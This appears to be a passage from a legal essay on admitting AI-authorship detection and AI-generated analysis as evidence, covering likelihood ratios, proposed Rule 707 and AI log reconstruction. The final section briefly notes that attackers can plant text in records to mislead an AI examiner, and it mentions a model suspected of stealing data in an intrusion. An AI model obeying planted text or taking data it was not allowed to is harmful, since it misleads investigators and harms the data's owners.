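In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court discussed a rape trial in which an expert had testified that one person in three million would match the DNA. Prompted by the prosecutor, she then agreed that there was a 99.99967% chance that the DNA came from the defendant. Lawyers call this inference the prosecutor's fallacy. She may also have understated how likely one of his brothers was to match. The Court nevertheless held that the evidence as a whole was enough to support the conviction.

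The 1% false positive rate is an average over other models, so a likelihood ratio based on it can greatly overstate the evidence when a related model is also a suspect. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the best-performing models attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. If Claude and Kimi K3 were the only suspects and equally likely, a result of "Claude" would raise the probability for Claude from 50% to at most 53%. Lab A's lawyers should therefore ask how often the test attributes a text to Lab A's model when the true source is a model trained on its outputs.

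Testing more texts helps less when the test's errors are not independent. If the website had published two articles, the test named A for both, and the errors were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 98 × 98, or 9,604. That would raise even a base rate of 5% to a probability of 99.8%. But if a model trained on A's outputs wrote both articles, the test would probably make the same mistake on both.

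The expert also has no special knowledge of the base rate, which depends on evidence such as contracts, invoices and who had access to which model. The expert would do better to give the likelihood ratio and show the jury what it implies for several base rates. Even a weak test is then useful. For example, if an invoice makes it 50% likely that the publisher used A's model, a likelihood ratio of nine raises this to 90%.

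English judges may be less willing to accept such numbers. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after an expert had used a likelihood ratio to assess a shoe mark, relying on uncertain figures for how common the shoes were. The court accepted such calculations for DNA, where the statistics are reliable. Many statisticians criticised the ruling, because an expert who leaves out the formula is still relying on a guess about how common the shoes are. But the court's concern would be justified if an expert gave a precise figure for how common a model's style is without measuring it.

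Even if the 98% figure were correct, the accountant would still have to prove causation and fault, so it would not be the probability that lab A is liable.

### What courts have decided so far

No well-known ruling addresses whether a statistical test can identify the model that wrote a text. The closest cases concern human authors and students.

In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI agent point out similarities between a defendant's known writings and anonymous ones, but did not let him say who had written the anonymous ones. Applying this compromise to AI seems backwards. It would let an expert point out that an article uses dashes the way Claude does, but not say which model wrote it. Jurors can't tell whether such a habit is rare without an expert's measurements of how often each model has it.

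*Harris v. Adams*, decided by a federal court in Massachusetts in 2024, involved a high school student punished for using AI in a history project. Detection software had flagged his text, but the school had better evidence. The document's history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes on it, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates, and his work cited books that do not exist. The court declined to order the school to change his grade while the case continued. It did not rule on the software under Rule 702, and the school did not need to prove which model he had used.

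### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies if the accountant calls an expert. He might instead have his lawyer's assistant paste the article into a detection website, then offer the printout, which reads "98% lab A", as evidence. The assistant can testify only that she ran the article through the website. The Committee says that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output offered this way, and proposed Rule 707 is meant to cover it.

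*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes evidence that a party acknowledges is AI-generated from evidence whose AI origin is hidden or disputed. Rule 707 concerns only acknowledged AI evidence, so it would cover the printout but not a fake video.

The Committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The draft applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if those requirements would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

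The Committee counted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers argued that AI outputs often work like expert testimony, so parties should not be able to use them to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. Federal public defenders told the Committee that such evidence was already appearing in their cases.

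The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, supported the rule's aim but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics also feared that a rule for AI evidence presented without an expert would encourage lawyers not to use one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is convincing, because a judge can already let a lay witness present an AI's conclusion without checking its reliability.

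The Department of Justice opposed Rule 707, arguing that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. But a judge would have to notice the problem first, and the accountant's printout looks much like an ordinary computer record. The American Association for Justice objected that the draft could cover geolocation data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Proskauer also reports the concern that expensive technical experts would give rich litigants an advantage. That concern is serious for the accountant, but an unreliable printout could just as easily be used against him.

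A submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed standards written for machines instead of Rule 702's "vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The Committee's reporter resisted this because courts would then apply one test to an AI result presented by an expert and a different test to one presented without an expert.

On 7 May 2026, the Committee considered three revised versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a middle course that ordinarily requires the party to provide an expert but lets the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances. The new draft also requires notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". The Committee chose to study it further instead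 of publishing it again, and in June the Standing Committee, which supervises the rules committees, took no action on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Before the October meeting in Boston, Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked whether the opposing party could meaningfully challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The draft's explanatory note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn juries that machines make mistakes, but such a warning would not tell the jury how often the particular test used to identify the model is wrong.

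Law360 attributes the project's later trouble to worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Judges could still use the draft's explanatory note as a checklist. It covers whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. The accountant's printout would probably fail unless the website published its error rates. Under the note, a judge would usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. That seems right for a model like Fable 5.2, whose stated reasons for naming a lab may not be the real ones.

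The definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That includes a classifier that names the most likely source, but it may not include a watermark detector that only counts green words and calculates a score. A jury would need to know the detector's false positive rate just as much as the classifier's.

### An AI's reconstruction of the logs

Investigators increasingly face logs too long for people to read. Suppose a provider hands over 17,600 recorded actions, and the claimant's lawyer asks an AI system to work out what happened. The system produces a timeline and concludes that a particular model stole the data.

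Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the Committee that an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in the data should face a stricter test. Roth made the same distinction. Under it, a list of all entries in the provider's log from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m. is a copy of part of the record. If an AI tool concludes that these entries show one model taking over another's work, that is an analysis, and the revised Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reached it reliably.

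A lawyer might try to avoid this by calling the timeline a summary. Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 allows summaries of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can inspect the originals. The rule covers a table that counts the entries, but an inference about who did what goes beyond summarising them.

If an expert adopts the AI's timeline as her own, Rule 702 requires her to do more than repeat it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report. The other side could at least question him about it, which it could not do with ChatGPT.

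The AI might name the right model but get other parts of the timeline wrong, for example by citing a log entry that does not exist or misreading the order of two commands. Such errors matter in court because a claim may depend on a single action, such as the copying of ten protected rows at Hugging Face. A test that scores only the final answer would miss them, so the expert should have the AI cite a log entry for every finding and then check the important findings against the raw log.

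She could check the rest by sampling. If she examined 200 randomly chosen findings and all were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. A timeline with 17,600 findings could still contain up to about 260 mistakes.

An attacker can mislead an AI examiner by planting text in the records. The examiner may also be one of the systems under suspicion, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Having a different company's model repeat the work would reduce this problem, though both models may still miss the same thing.

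A Washington State judge faced a related question in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple murder case, when the defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique and the software used opaque methods to show what the model predicted should be there. The original video was still available, as a log's original entries would be if the company had kept them.
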